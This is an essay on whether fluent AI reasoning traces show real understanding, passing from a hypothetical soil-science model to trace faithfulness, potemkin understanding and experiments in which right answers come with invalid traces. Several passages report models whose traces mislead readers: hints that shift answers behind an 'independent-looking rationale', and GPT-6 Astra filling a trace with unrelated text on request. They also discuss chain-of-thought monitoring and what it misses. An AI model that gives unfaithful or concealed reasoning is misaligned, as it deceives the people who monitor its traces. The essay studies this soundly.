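# Fluent AI Reasoning as Evidence of Domain Understanding, and the Use of Trace Reading in Evaluation

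## Reasoning traces and the claims people draw from them

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers. Names for this working include chain of thought, thinking text and reasoning trace. A transcript is the fuller record of a run, with the prompts, the trace, any tool use and the answer. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), John Pavlus described traces as "streams of synthetic text" and admitted to some whiplash over how to interpret them. Researchers at Apple had called the reasoning an illusion, and soon afterwards models of the same kind were winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Many people who read traces conclude that the model understands its subject.

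Suppose a team at a farm supplier takes an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, and fine-tunes it on soil science, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of textbooks, field guides and laboratory reports. The team then gives the model ten soil questions and finds the reasoning traces impressive. The model writes a line about clay content before recommending anything, uses technical terms in the right places, and at one point goes back over a doubtful pH reading. The team also tries four questions on other subjects, such as contract law and bridge loads, and gets shorter, flatter traces. The team declares the model an expert in soil, although nobody has marked its answers.

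One of the ten questions is easy to check by hand. A laboratory finds that a soil has a cation exchange capacity (roughly, the quantity of positively charged ions that its clay and organic matter can hold) of 20 units, and that sodium takes up 4 of them. The question is whether the soil is sodic, meaning that it holds so much sodium that its clay tends to disperse in water and seal the surface. A common American rule sets the threshold at 15 percent of capacity. Sodium takes up 20 percent here, so the soil is sodic.

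### How a model comes to write a trace

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the prompt and everything the model has written so far. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how these systems work, gives the example of a reasoning model asked for two numbers with a sum of 10 and a product of 21. The model might first write down 5 and 5, work out that the product is 25, and then try 3 and 7. The failed attempt stays in the trace and affects what follows. The trace thus works as a scratch pad, and each extra token gives the model a little more computation before it answers.

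The habit comes from a late stage of training. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the usual procedure, using DeepSeek R1 as their example. The developer collects problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes attempts at each problem, each consisting of a trace and a final answer. The program checks only the final answer, and the developer then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with correct answers more likely and the rest less likely. Kambhampati and colleagues write that the procedure comes with "no guarantees of trace correctness".

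In the sodium question, for example, one attempt divides 4 by 20, gets 20 percent and ends with "sodic". Another multiplies 4 by 20, gets 80 and states that 80 is well above 15. It also ends with "sodic" and receives the same reward.

Rewarding only the final answer still affects the steps. If the multiplying model is given a soil with 1 unit of sodium in 20, it gets 20 and answers "sodic". The true figure is 5 percent, so the answer is wrong and earns no reward. Over many problems, this training weeds out steps that lead to wrong answers, but it puts no such pressure on bad steps that happen to leave the answer unchanged, or on steps that have no bearing on it. Developers can also grade the steps, either by paying people to label them or by training a second model to do so, but the DeepSeek recipe does neither.

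DeepSeek trained its first attempt, R1-Zero, using only the reinforcement learning described above, and its traces tended to mix English and Chinese. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that DeepSeek added data and filtering steps to the released version, R1, specifically to reduce this mixing. A reader who finds R1's traces clear is therefore responding in part to DeepSeek's work on readability.

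OpenAI leaves the reasoning steps ungraded for a safety reason. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), explains in *An Alien Mind* that the company optimises the outcome of the reasoning and tries not to supervise the reasoning itself, so that a model has no direct incentive in training to keep misaligned ideas out of its trace. This is a good policy for people who read traces to catch misbehaviour, but it also means that nobody has been correcting the soil science in traces that others read to find out whether a model knows the subject.

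### Four claims in one verdict

In its verdict, the soil team treats four separate claims as one: that the answers are right, that the traces are valid, that the traces are faithful, and that the system understands the domain. Any one of these can be false even if the others are true.

An answer is right only if it matches the actual soil. Suppose a technician typed 4 where the instrument read 0.4. The true share of sodium is then 2 percent, and the soil is not sodic. The model divided correctly, based its answer on the division, and may know a great deal about soil, but its answer is still wrong. A grower who acts on it will pay for a treatment the field does not need.

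A trace is valid if its written steps, taken as an argument, correctly derive the answer from the problem. The attempt that multiplied 4 by 20 is invalid, though its answer is right. It might still be a faithful record, since the model may have multiplied. A single slip of this kind doesn't prove ignorance, because agronomists make them too. The gap between validity and correctness also appears outside invented examples. Kambhampati and colleagues survey experiments that rigorously check written steps, and report that the steps' logical validity is lacking.

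A trace is faithful if the written steps reflect what led the model to its answer. Suppose the sodium question includes a remark that the neighbour has already ordered gypsum, the standard treatment for sodic soil. The model writes out the division correctly and answers "sodic". But when someone deletes the remark and asks the question many more times, the model answers "sodic" noticeably less often. The remark influenced the answer but appears nowhere in the trace, so the trace is not fully faithful, even though the answer is right, the argument is valid, and the model may well have a good knowledge of soil.

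OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the company's new model in September, describes similar tests. The testers make a controlled change to a task, such as adding a hint, and check whether a second model can detect the change's influence by reading the trace. On two of the test sets, one of them consisting of health questions, the change shifted Astra's answers while the trace gave "an independent-looking rationale", so someone reading only the trace would have had little reason to suspect that influence.

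A model can give a correct answer with a valid, faithful trace and still not understand the domain. Suppose the fine-tuned model has learned only to divide sodium by capacity and compare the result with 15 percent. Its answer to the original question is right, its trace is valid, and the trace is faithful because that rule produced the answer. Suppose the model is then asked how a season of heavy rain will affect a soil that is both salty and sodic. Salt in the soil water helps hold clay together, so when rain washes the salt out and leaves the sodium behind, the clay disperses and the soil gets worse. A model that has only the rule could easily answer that the rain will help.

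On a modest reading, a model understands a domain if it gets questions like that one right across the subject, including questions nobody prepared it for. A claim of understanding therefore covers a very large number of answers, most of which no one has asked for yet, while the other three claims each concern one answer or one trace at a time.

The claims are related. A valid argument from true premises cannot end in a wrong answer, and a system that understands soil will presumably be right about soil more often than one that doesn't. Still, checking one claim would not justify asserting the others, and the team noticed that the traces sounded right without checking any of the claims.

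### Style, knowledge and the choice of questions

The team would probably object that it compared the model's writing on two subjects. The model wrote like an expert about soil but not about contract law, so the team would argue that the fine-tuning must have taught it something about soil.

A prompt is in-domain when its subject, format or difficulty falls within the range that the model's training covered, and out-of-domain when it doesn't. The same prompt can be both. For example, a soil question phrased as a farmer's rambling phone message is in-domain by subject but out-of-domain by format for a model trained on textbooks. The team's ten soil questions were textbook questions, in-domain by subject, format and difficulty. Its other four questions were out-of-domain by subject.

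Fine-tuning on soil texts can change both a model's domain knowledge and its response style. Domain knowledge shows up in whether the model's claims about soil are true. Response style is the vocabulary, tone, layout and habits of reasoning in the text, apart from whether the claims are true. Either change would produce the contrast that the team saw. A model that had only learned to sound like a soil scientist would still sound like one on soil questions, but not on questions about bridges.

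Habits of reasoning are also a matter of style, which is easy to forget because they look like thought. Traces are full of "hmm" and "wait a minute". DeepSeek pointed to an "aha" in one of R1's traces as a sign that the model had a sudden realisation. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that the only difference between the model just before the "aha" and just after it is one more token in its context. The word "aha" is weak evidence of an insight, even if one doesn't accept their broader position that people should stop describing this text as reasoning or thinking.

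The source of the ten questions also matters. If the team took them from the ends of chapters in the same textbooks, the model could have been repeating worked solutions. A held-out test guards against this because the developer keeps its questions and answers out of the training data and doesn't look at them while tuning the model. The team would have learned more from the model's score on a held-out test of new soil problems than from the ten traces.

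### What a reader can see in late 2026

The soil team started from an open-weight model, so it could at least read the raw traces, the unedited text the model wrote before its answers. DeepSeek R1's traces are also available in full, and they often run to pages even for simple problems. Users of the leading closed models usually see less of the trace.

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* states that no display setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but on current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, they have to request it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* states that the company does not expose raw reasoning tokens but offers an optional summary, and Google's *Gemini thinking* likewise describes "thought summaries" of the model's raw thoughts. According to Pachocki, OpenAI made this choice mainly to protect the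 trace from pressure to look good, and to a lesser extent to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's.

OpenAI's documentation includes a sample summary of a model's reasoning about the capital of France. The summary has several first-person sentences about keeping the reply brief while perhaps adding a hint of the city's charm, followed by the answer, Paris. It is fluent, but some of that fluency may come from the summariser rather than the model. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, which may well be true, but a slip such as multiplying 4 by 20 is hardly a key idea, and a summariser could omit or correct it. Someone who reads only summaries therefore cannot tell whether the raw trace was valid, and has even less evidence about whether it was faithful.

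Outsiders cannot easily fill the gap from what the companies publish. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a paper at ICML 2026, proposes four indicators that developers should disclose, covering the quality of traces and how well monitoring them works. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of the three discloses all four. The paper also recommends that developers give third parties access to the traces.

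Even a raw trace may leave out part of the model's reasoning. This became a public argument in the first days of September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) first reported that GPT-6 Astra, then about to be released, used a looping architecture. An ordinary model passes each token through its stack of layers once. A looped model sends it through some of the same layers again before producing any text. In one small open model that Raschka describes, the token goes through 22 blocks of layers twice, which gives 44 steps of computation from 22 blocks' worth of parameters. Jeremy Kahn (2026) explained in Fortune, in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …*, that part of the model's reasoning is therefore not in natural language and people cannot read it.

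People disagree about how much this matters for Astra. Kahn says that the final answer is the only readable output of looped models in general, but this is too strong for Astra, which still writes traces, some of which OpenAI has published. OpenAI had not officially confirmed the architecture when Raschka wrote about it later that month, though he thought the report very likely true. Raschka quotes Pachocki's public reply that the depth of computation in Astra is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". All language models do some computing between tokens, so on that figure Astra would do somewhat more of this. The forum essay *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026) describes the figure as reassuring for now, and its main concern is that developers could later increase the number of loops.

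The traces themselves are much less disputed. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but says this was unintentional. In the system card, OpenAI describes Astra's traces as shorter and less informative than those of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often empty or nearly empty. Raschka suggests a harmless explanation, comparing the model to a well-prepared student who uses less scratch paper in an exam. If that is right, a model may write down less the better it knows a subject, which is a problem for anyone who judges its expertise by reading its traces.

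Astra can also write a trace that has nothing to do with its answer. OpenAI asked it which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else in the trace. Astra filled the trace with descriptions of sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. In tests with a set of instructions about how to write the trace, Astra complied in 60.9 percent of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 percent, among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens.

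In these tests, OpenAI told the model to do something odd, and a question of pure recall needs little reasoning. OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra can conceal reasoning that a task requires, and in its tests a monitor that reads the traces still does substantially better than one that sees only the model's actions. So traces are informative, especially when a problem is too hard to solve without writing anything down. The sodium question is probably not that hard, since it takes only one division and one comparison.

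## The argument from good explanation to understanding

The argument behind the soil team's verdict is better than the team's use of it. Nobody can memorise an explanation for every possible question about soil. So if a system keeps explaining unfamiliar cases well, even when a sceptical questioner picks them, the most likely reason is that it understands soil.

Philosophers call this an inference to the best explanation. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) describes it as inferring, from among competing hypotheses, the one that would best explain the evidence if it were true. Such inferences are defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn the conclusion even when the reasoning was sensible. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on which hypotheses are compared.

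The idea is old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Turing Test* quotes René Descartes's remark that reason is a "universal instrument", useful in every kind of situation. Descartes thought a machine would need a separate arrangement of parts for each situation, and that no real machine could have enough of them. Turing (1950) was more hopeful about machines, and pointed out that examiners already use an oral examination, or viva voce, to find out whether someone really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In Turing's example, an examiner asks the writer of a sonnet why the poem mentions a summer's day and not a spring day. The writer replies that spring wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests a winter's day, which would scan, but the writer objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner brings up Christmas, the writer answers that a winter's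 day means a typical one. A prepared speech would be of little use in such an examination, because the questions follow up on the answers.

This argument requires apt explanations and new cases, and the soil team had made sure of neither.

### Why it works for students

Suppose a student explains that gypsum helps a sodic soil because its calcium replaces the sodium. The teacher asks whether table salt would help too, and the student says no, because it would only add sodium. The teacher has learned a good deal about the student's understanding from these two answers, since a student can't memorize a reply to every follow-up question and learning the subject is usually less work than faking it.

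People also tend to make the same few predictable mistakes. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who believes that a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables. That person's haikus will all be wrong in the same way. An examiner who knows the usual mistakes can write a handful of questions that catch them, so an exam can cover a tiny part of a subject and still be informative about the rest.

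Exams sometimes fail to test understanding. Some students pass by memorising old papers, and some talk well about things they barely grasp. But examiners know about these tricks and can change the questions.

### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine that could pass a conversation test without understanding anything. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which at least one party makes sense. When the examiner types a sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the examiner replies, the machine repeats the process with the conversations that begin with those three sentences. Block suggests that the programmers might simulate a definite personality by writing whatever his Aunt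 Bertha would say.

Block's machine would respond sensibly to anything, yet he concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to a chess player who plays two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. The games look brilliant, but they are not evidence of the player's own ability. Block therefore holds that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

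Nobody could build the machine. Block calculates that if there are about 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, there are 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. But he argues that the machine is still a counterexample to defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, because a counterexample to a definition only has to be logically possible.

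Critics have also attacked the example itself. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argues that someone could in principle derive the table automatically from a program that models a mind, without programmers inventing replies. In that case, it is no longer obvious that the table lacks intelligence.

The soil team wants to know what its actual model, stored in a file of ordinary size, is like, and it can investigate this without settling the definition. For this purpose, it matters a great deal that the table is impossible. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Scott Aaronson (2011) describes how critics of a similar thought experiment have used this point. They argue that if a compact, efficient program passes a conversation test, something must explain how it does so without the table. Their explanation is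 that the program has representations of abstract concepts and capacities for learning and reasoning.

The evidence from language models also counts against lookup. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12. A system that can handle new cases must therefore be doing something other than lookup. In the second part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Millière and Buckner reviewed behavioural tests and studies of models' inner workings, and concluded that language models are, broadly, more than approximate lookup tables. Quanta Magazine reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model took one attempt to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, which had no known solution for the model to look up.

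Still, this rules out only one competing hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even if the giant table is impossible, other ways to imitate intelligence may be possible. Block mentions one, a smaller table combined with the tricks of Joseph Weizenbaum's early chat program, which imitated a psychiatrist. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, the program picked out the word "father" and asked what else came to mind about him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private.

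The size argument also applies only to open-ended questioning. Ten end-of-chapter textbook questions and their worked solutions fit on a few sheets of paper. The argument therefore doesn't rule out the competing hypothesis for the soil model, which is that it relies on a learned way of writing about soil, some memorised solutions and a few rules such as the 15 percent threshold.

### When a human exam is valid for a model

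Mancoridis and colleagues ask when an exam written for people can test a model's understanding of a concept. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels each relevant piece of text 1 if it is a valid use of the concept under that interpretation and 0 if it isn't. One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. *F_h* is the set of interpretations people might have, including *f*\* and misunderstandings, and *F_l* is the corresponding set for language models.

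A keystone set is a smallest set of questions such that any human interpretation that answers them all correctly must be the correct interpretation, *f*\*. Suppose that students misunderstand "sodic" in only two ways: some think it means salty, and others think it means having a high pH. Two soils are then enough to catch both mistakes, one salty and one with a high pH, each with little sodium relative to its cation exchange capacity. A student who calls both soils non-sodic must understand the concept, because students make no other mistakes about it. But a model could pass without understanding the concept, by calling every soil non-sodic.

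The exam is valid for models if *F_l* = *F_h*, that is, if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people, though it is enough that models make no mistakes that people don't. Mancoridis and colleagues call it potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend, when a model answers the keystone questions correctly but misinterprets the concept.

To find out how often this happens, they tested seven models on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. Each model first defined each concept, and 94.2 percent of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly by deciding whether something was an example, producing an example under constraints, and editing a text so that it became an example or stopped being one.

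The models failed 40 percent of the production tasks and 40 percent of the editing tasks. They got a little over a quarter of the classification questions wrong. The reported classification rate is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate so that 1 would equal chance, which is half the questions wrong. DeepSeek-R1, which writes a long trace before answering, did about as badly as the others, with reported rates of 0.47 for classification, 0.39 for production and 0.52 for editing.

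In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that rhymed, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme. To look for such conflicts more systematically, the researchers had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate query which it was. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 0.03.

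To address the objection that a definition alone is a weak test, the researchers simulated longer exams in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly. Its performance on further questions improved only modestly.

The lack of a proper human comparison is a bigger problem. A potemkin is by definition a failure that a person who passed the keystone wouldn't make, but the study didn't give people the same tasks and supports this only with examples of failures that seem inhuman. Plenty of students who can define the sunk cost fallacy would disagree with an expert about whether a particular Reddit post commits it, which is roughly what one of the classification tasks involved. Millière and Buckner also report that as models become more capable, their errors on many reasoning tasks come to resemble human ones, which would bring *F_l* closer to *F_h*.

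All the models tested are now old, and current ones would probably do much better, so the tested models' failure rates don't transfer to a model from late 2026. But the condition *F_l* = *F_h* still applies to the newer model, and a good definition or a fluent trace can't show that the condition holds.

### What a failure shows

Inferring a lack of understanding from failed tasks, as in the potemkin results, can also go wrong. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows the distinction between competence and performance from the study of language and child development. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when prompted to show that knowledge.

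Babies seem to know that things fall, even though they drop their favourite toys. When psychologists show them an object floating without support, they stare at it longer than at one resting on a surface, as if surprised. They drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands.

Firestone gives a similar case from image recognition. A network that could choose only from a fixed list of labels confidently labelled a pattern of bars and swirls as a crossword puzzle. This looks like a bizarre mistake, but when Firestone and a colleague restricted people's choices in a similar way, the people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.

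The distinction also undermines the soil team's inference, because two systems can perform alike for different reasons. A soil scientist and the fine-tuned model may both write about clay content before making a recommendation. The scientist may do so because clay affects the recommendation, and the model because the textbooks it was trained on usually put clay first.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to language models, whose performance can depend on the prompt's format, how the software splits words into tokens, and restrictions on the output. Token splitting could matter for the rhyming task, since a model receives tokens rather than sounds. In the soil case, a marking program that accepts only a single letter would mark a correct paragraph wrong. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) states the general rule that a failure shows a capacity is missing only if no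 equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with having that capacity.

Anyone can abuse this rule by blaming every failure on the test's format. The remedy is to remove the suspected obstacle and test again. Researchers once thought that chimpanzees might fail to learn English only because of their vocal tracts, so they taught a chimpanzee, Nim, to sign. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it much more likely that chimpanzees and humans really do differ in their capacity for language. Firestone also describes nine image networks that could tell whether two shapes touched but did little better than guessing at whether the shapes were the same. The networks chose between the same two labels that people did, so a restricted choice of answers could not explain the failure.

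### How much a fluent trace should count

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the alternative is true. To update an estimate, one multiplies the odds by this ratio:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose the soil model either understands soil or only writes in the style of someone who does, though real models can fall in between. Before reading anything, the team puts the probability that the model understands soil at 30 percent, or odds of 3 to 7. All the numbers here are invented.

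If the model understands soil, it will very probably write fluent traces, say with probability 0.95. If it has only the style, it will probably still write them, say with probability 0.80, because fine-tuning can transfer a style. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19, so fluent traces raise the estimated probability that the model understands soil from 30 percent to about 34 percent.

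Suppose the team gives the model a held-out test that a model with understanding would pass with probability 0.80 and a model with only the style would pass with probability 0.05. The likelihood ratio for a pass is 16 in favor of understanding.

| Evidence | Probability if it understands | Probability if it has only the style | Likelihood ratio | Estimate, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
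| Fluent traces | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 34% |
| Pass on the held-out test | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 | 87% |
| Fail on the held-out test | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 8% |

A model with understanding is less likely to pass this test than to write a fluent trace, but passing is better evidence of understanding because a model with only the style would rarely pass. People who are impressed by a trace tend to think about how naturally an expert would have written it (the 0.95) and forget how likely a model with only the style is to write one too (the 0.80).

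The same calculation shows why the argument works better for students. If a student who didn't understand soil had only a 0.10 chance of explaining new cases fluently, the ratio would be 9.5 and the estimate would rise from 30 percent to about 80 percent. A teacher who reads model traces the way they read students' explanations is in effect using 0.10 when the right figure may be 0.80.

The estimate stays near 34 percent even if the team reads ten fluent traces instead of one, because one learned style produces all ten. A model that has picked up the style well enough to write one fluent trace about soil will almost certainly write the next nine, whether or not it understands anything. The probability of ten fluent traces is therefore still close to 0.80 for a model with only the style and close to 0.95 for one that understands. Multiplying the odds by 1.19 ten times would take the estimate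 to about 70 percent, but this treats the traces as independent, which would make the probability of ten fluent traces from a model with only the style 0.80 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent.

An agronomist who checks the ten traces and finds their claims about soil true has better evidence of understanding than one who only reads them, because a model with only the style would often get such claims wrong. Even then, ten questions that all depend on the 15 percent rule would mostly test the same thing.

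### What "understands a domain" can mean

It is still unclear what the 30 percent above is a probability of. People who say that a model understands soil may mean that it uses the ideas correctly in new cases, that it recognises errors, or that it has a suitable internal model of how soil works. A model can meet one of these criteria and not another, as when GPT-4o failed to use its rhyme scheme but recognised the error.

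The modest reading of understanding requires correct use, which is probably what a grower who wants advice cares about most. The evidence for it is correct answers to held-out questions, such as what a wet season will do to a soil that is both salty and sodic. The questions should vary in wording, format and subject, since a model may fail because of the format or succeed by repeating a memorised pattern.

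To test for error recognition, the team could show the model laboratory reports and ask which contain mistakes. One report might multiply sodium by capacity instead of dividing. The set also has to include correct reports, because a model that rejected everything would catch every mistake. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), six models were much better at finding mistakes in definitions than at accepting correct ones. The researchers suggest that the models had learned superficial relationships between terms, which let them notice a word out of place but not judge whether a definition was complete.

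A system has an internal model of soil if it represents sodium, calcium, salt and clay and how they affect one another, and uses that representation to work out its answers. Good answers to varied new questions make this more likely, but *Representation in large language models* argues that such tests don't necessarily establish it. Researchers would have to find the activity inside the system that seems to represent the sodium level, change it, and check that the answers about drainage and gypsum change as they should. A trace can suggest where to look, but it can't replace this experiment, because the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer.

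## Experiments that check the written steps against the answer

A reasoning trace about soil is hard to grade because an agronomist has to decide what a vague sentence meant, whether a missing step matters, and which assumptions were reasonable. Several research groups have avoided this difficulty by training small models on artificial problems, where a program can check every written step.

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) ran the fullest set of these experiments in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. They used problems from iGSM, a generator of school-style word problems that Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) built in *Physics of Language Models* to study how language models learn to reason. Ye and colleagues concluded that their models learn to reason and plan. Puduppully and colleagues trained the same kind of model on the same kind of problem and concluded that the traces alone can't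 support that claim.

### The manatee problem

One of the problems goes roughly as follows. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as there are manatees in each salt marsh. Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the small intestine). Each estuary has 2 walruses. Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea. How many organs does a salt marsh have?

The biology is nonsense, but the problem has a definite answer. The arithmetic wraps around at 23, like a clock with 23 hours, so 23 counts as 0 and 24 as 1. The correct trace gives each quantity a letter and works through them in order:

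1. Ilea per manatee: w = 18.
2. Manatees per marsh: A = 3 + 18 = 21.
3. Salivary glands per manatee: Q = A = 21.
4. Organs per manatee: m = Q + w = 21 + 18 = 39, which wraps around to 16.
5. Organs per marsh: z = A × m = 21 × 16 = 336, which wraps around to 14.

The walruses are a distraction. The problem also doesn't give the number of organs per manatee, so the model has to have learned that glands and ilea are both organs and that it should add their counts. This problem takes five operations, and the generator can make problems that take many more.

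The generator records which quantities each quantity depends on, and the checking program compares the model's trace with this record. Every letter in a calculation must already be defined. Each definition must use exactly the quantities recorded for it, the arithmetic must be right, and the trace must end with the quantity in the question. Writing 21 × 16 = 15 fails the arithmetic check. Calculating a manatee's organs as A + w instead of Q + w fails the dependency check, even though A and Q are both 21 and the total is the same.

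The program ignores how a step combines its quantities, so it can pass a faulty step. In one trace that passed, the model multiplied the number of crocodiles by the number of bones per lizard, and the number of lizards by the number of bones per crocodile, and got the wrong answer.

### Right answers with invalid traces

Puduppully and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model, very small by current standards, from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations. Every training problem came with a correct trace with no unnecessary steps. They then tested the model on 4,096 new problems at each difficulty level, including problems longer than any in its training.

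| Operations | Answers that are right | Right answers with an invalid trace | Share of those invalid traces that pass every syntactic and arithmetic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 78.1% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 51.2% |

On problems with 15 operations, a right answer almost always comes with a valid trace, but at 23 operations nearly a third of right answers come with an invalid one. A reader could find the fault in about half of those invalid traces only by comparing them with the problem. The checker found no arithmetic errors in any of the invalid traces that ended in right answers, so redoing the calculations would not have exposed them. Most of the traces that failed the simpler checks didn't parse, for instance because the model used an undefined letter.

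In a typical hidden error, the problem defines the number of a stork's thalami as 7 more than the number of an owl's organs, but the model adds 7 to the number of the owl's cells. Both owl quantities are 0, so the answer is still correct. On problems with 23 operations, 377 traces with correct answers passed the simpler checks but used the wrong inputs in at least one step. In 234 of them, the wrong quantity had the same value as the right one or the step gave the same result, and in another 119 the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero.

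These coincidences are common because every number is between 0 and 22 and multiplying by zero always gives zero. A model that always answered 0 would score about 15 percent. So the 31.6 percent shouldn't be applied to other subjects. A mistake would be less likely to lead to the right answer if the question called for a precise number, and more likely if it called for a yes or no, such as whether a soil is sodic.

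The figure also depends on the model. Puduppully and colleagues got similar results from a second training run and from a run twice as long. But Ye and colleagues had reported that their model gave both a right answer and a valid trace on 76.8 percent of problems with 23 operations, compared with 39.7 percent for the new model, so at most 23.2 percent of their model's right answers could have come with invalid traces. The exact figure seems less secure than the overall pattern, in which a right answer becomes weaker evidence of a valid trace as problems get longer than those in training.

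The reverse inference, from a valid trace to a right answer, is much more reliable. At 23 operations, 68 percent of right answers had valid traces, compared with 6 percent of wrong answers. The likelihood ratio is about 11, so a valid trace is strong evidence that the answer is right. But the checker could establish validity only because it had a complete record of how each problem worked, and nobody has such a record for soil.

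### Training on damaged traces

If a model needs good reasoning in its traces to get the right answers, then training it on bad traces should ruin its answers. Puduppully and colleagues tested this by damaging the traces while keeping the problems and answers the same.

In one experiment, the researchers gave each training problem a trace from an unrelated problem. In another, they shuffled the tokens in the first part of each trace and left the rest intact. They also trained a model with no traces.

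| Traces used in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

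The model trained on swapped traces never produced a valid trace. For a question about a shark's bones, it wrote several tidy lines about canned peas and broth, then gave the correct answer, 11. It correctly answered 82 percent of problems within its training range, which makes irrelevant reasoning seem to work almost as well as relevant reasoning.

But the model with no trace did better, at 88 percent, so the swapped traces did not help. Both models could solve short problems without a useful trace, and more than two-thirds of the test problems in that range had seven operations or fewer. On problems of exactly 15 operations, the model with swapped traces got only 20 percent right, not far above the score for always answering 0.

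After training on shuffled traces, the model writes a jumble of words, letters and numbers, followed by clear sentences, and none of its traces passes the checker. The lightest shuffling scrambled about a fifth of the tokens, yet the model trained on it matched the one trained on correct traces at every level. With 30 percent of sentences shuffled, the model got 75 percent right at 15 operations, three times the score of the model with no trace.

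The jumbled text must contain something useful. In one example, the first clear sentences after it use the values 13 for B and 22 for K. Both values are correct, though no reader could follow how the model got them. So a trace can help a model a great deal even if a reader learns very little from it.

These results don't show that the content of a trace is irrelevant. With correct traces, the model solved 83 percent of 20-operation problems, compared with 18 percent without a trace. Heavier shuffling removed most of that advantage, and when three-quarters or more of the sentences were shuffled, the models mostly failed to finish the longer problems.

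### Do short traces show planning?

Ye and colleagues noticed that their models almost never calculated anything the answer didn't require. Suppose a problem defines X as 3 + 2, E as 3 + X and Y as X + 2, and asks for Y. The shortest solution calculates X and then Y, and leaves out E. A model that writes this solution seems to have worked out in advance that E is unnecessary, which Ye and colleagues took as a sign of planning.

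Puduppully and colleagues point out that the original model's training traces never contained an unnecessary step. They trained another model on valid traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, needed or not. At 15 operations, only 40 percent of its traces avoided unnecessary quantities, compared with 99.9 percent for the original model. When one training trace in ten was as short as possible, the figure rose to 74 percent.

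This shows that the models learned to be brief from their training data, but it gives little evidence of how they do it. A student who leaves out unnecessary steps only because the teacher does would still have to work out which steps are unnecessary in each new problem.

A second experiment tests planning more directly. Every training problem asks for the quantity at the end of the chain, the one that nothing else depends on. A model could therefore leave out the walruses by working toward that quantity, without using the question to decide what it needs. To check for this, Puduppully and colleagues kept the text of each problem but asked about a different quantity, a test that Ye and colleagues had also used.

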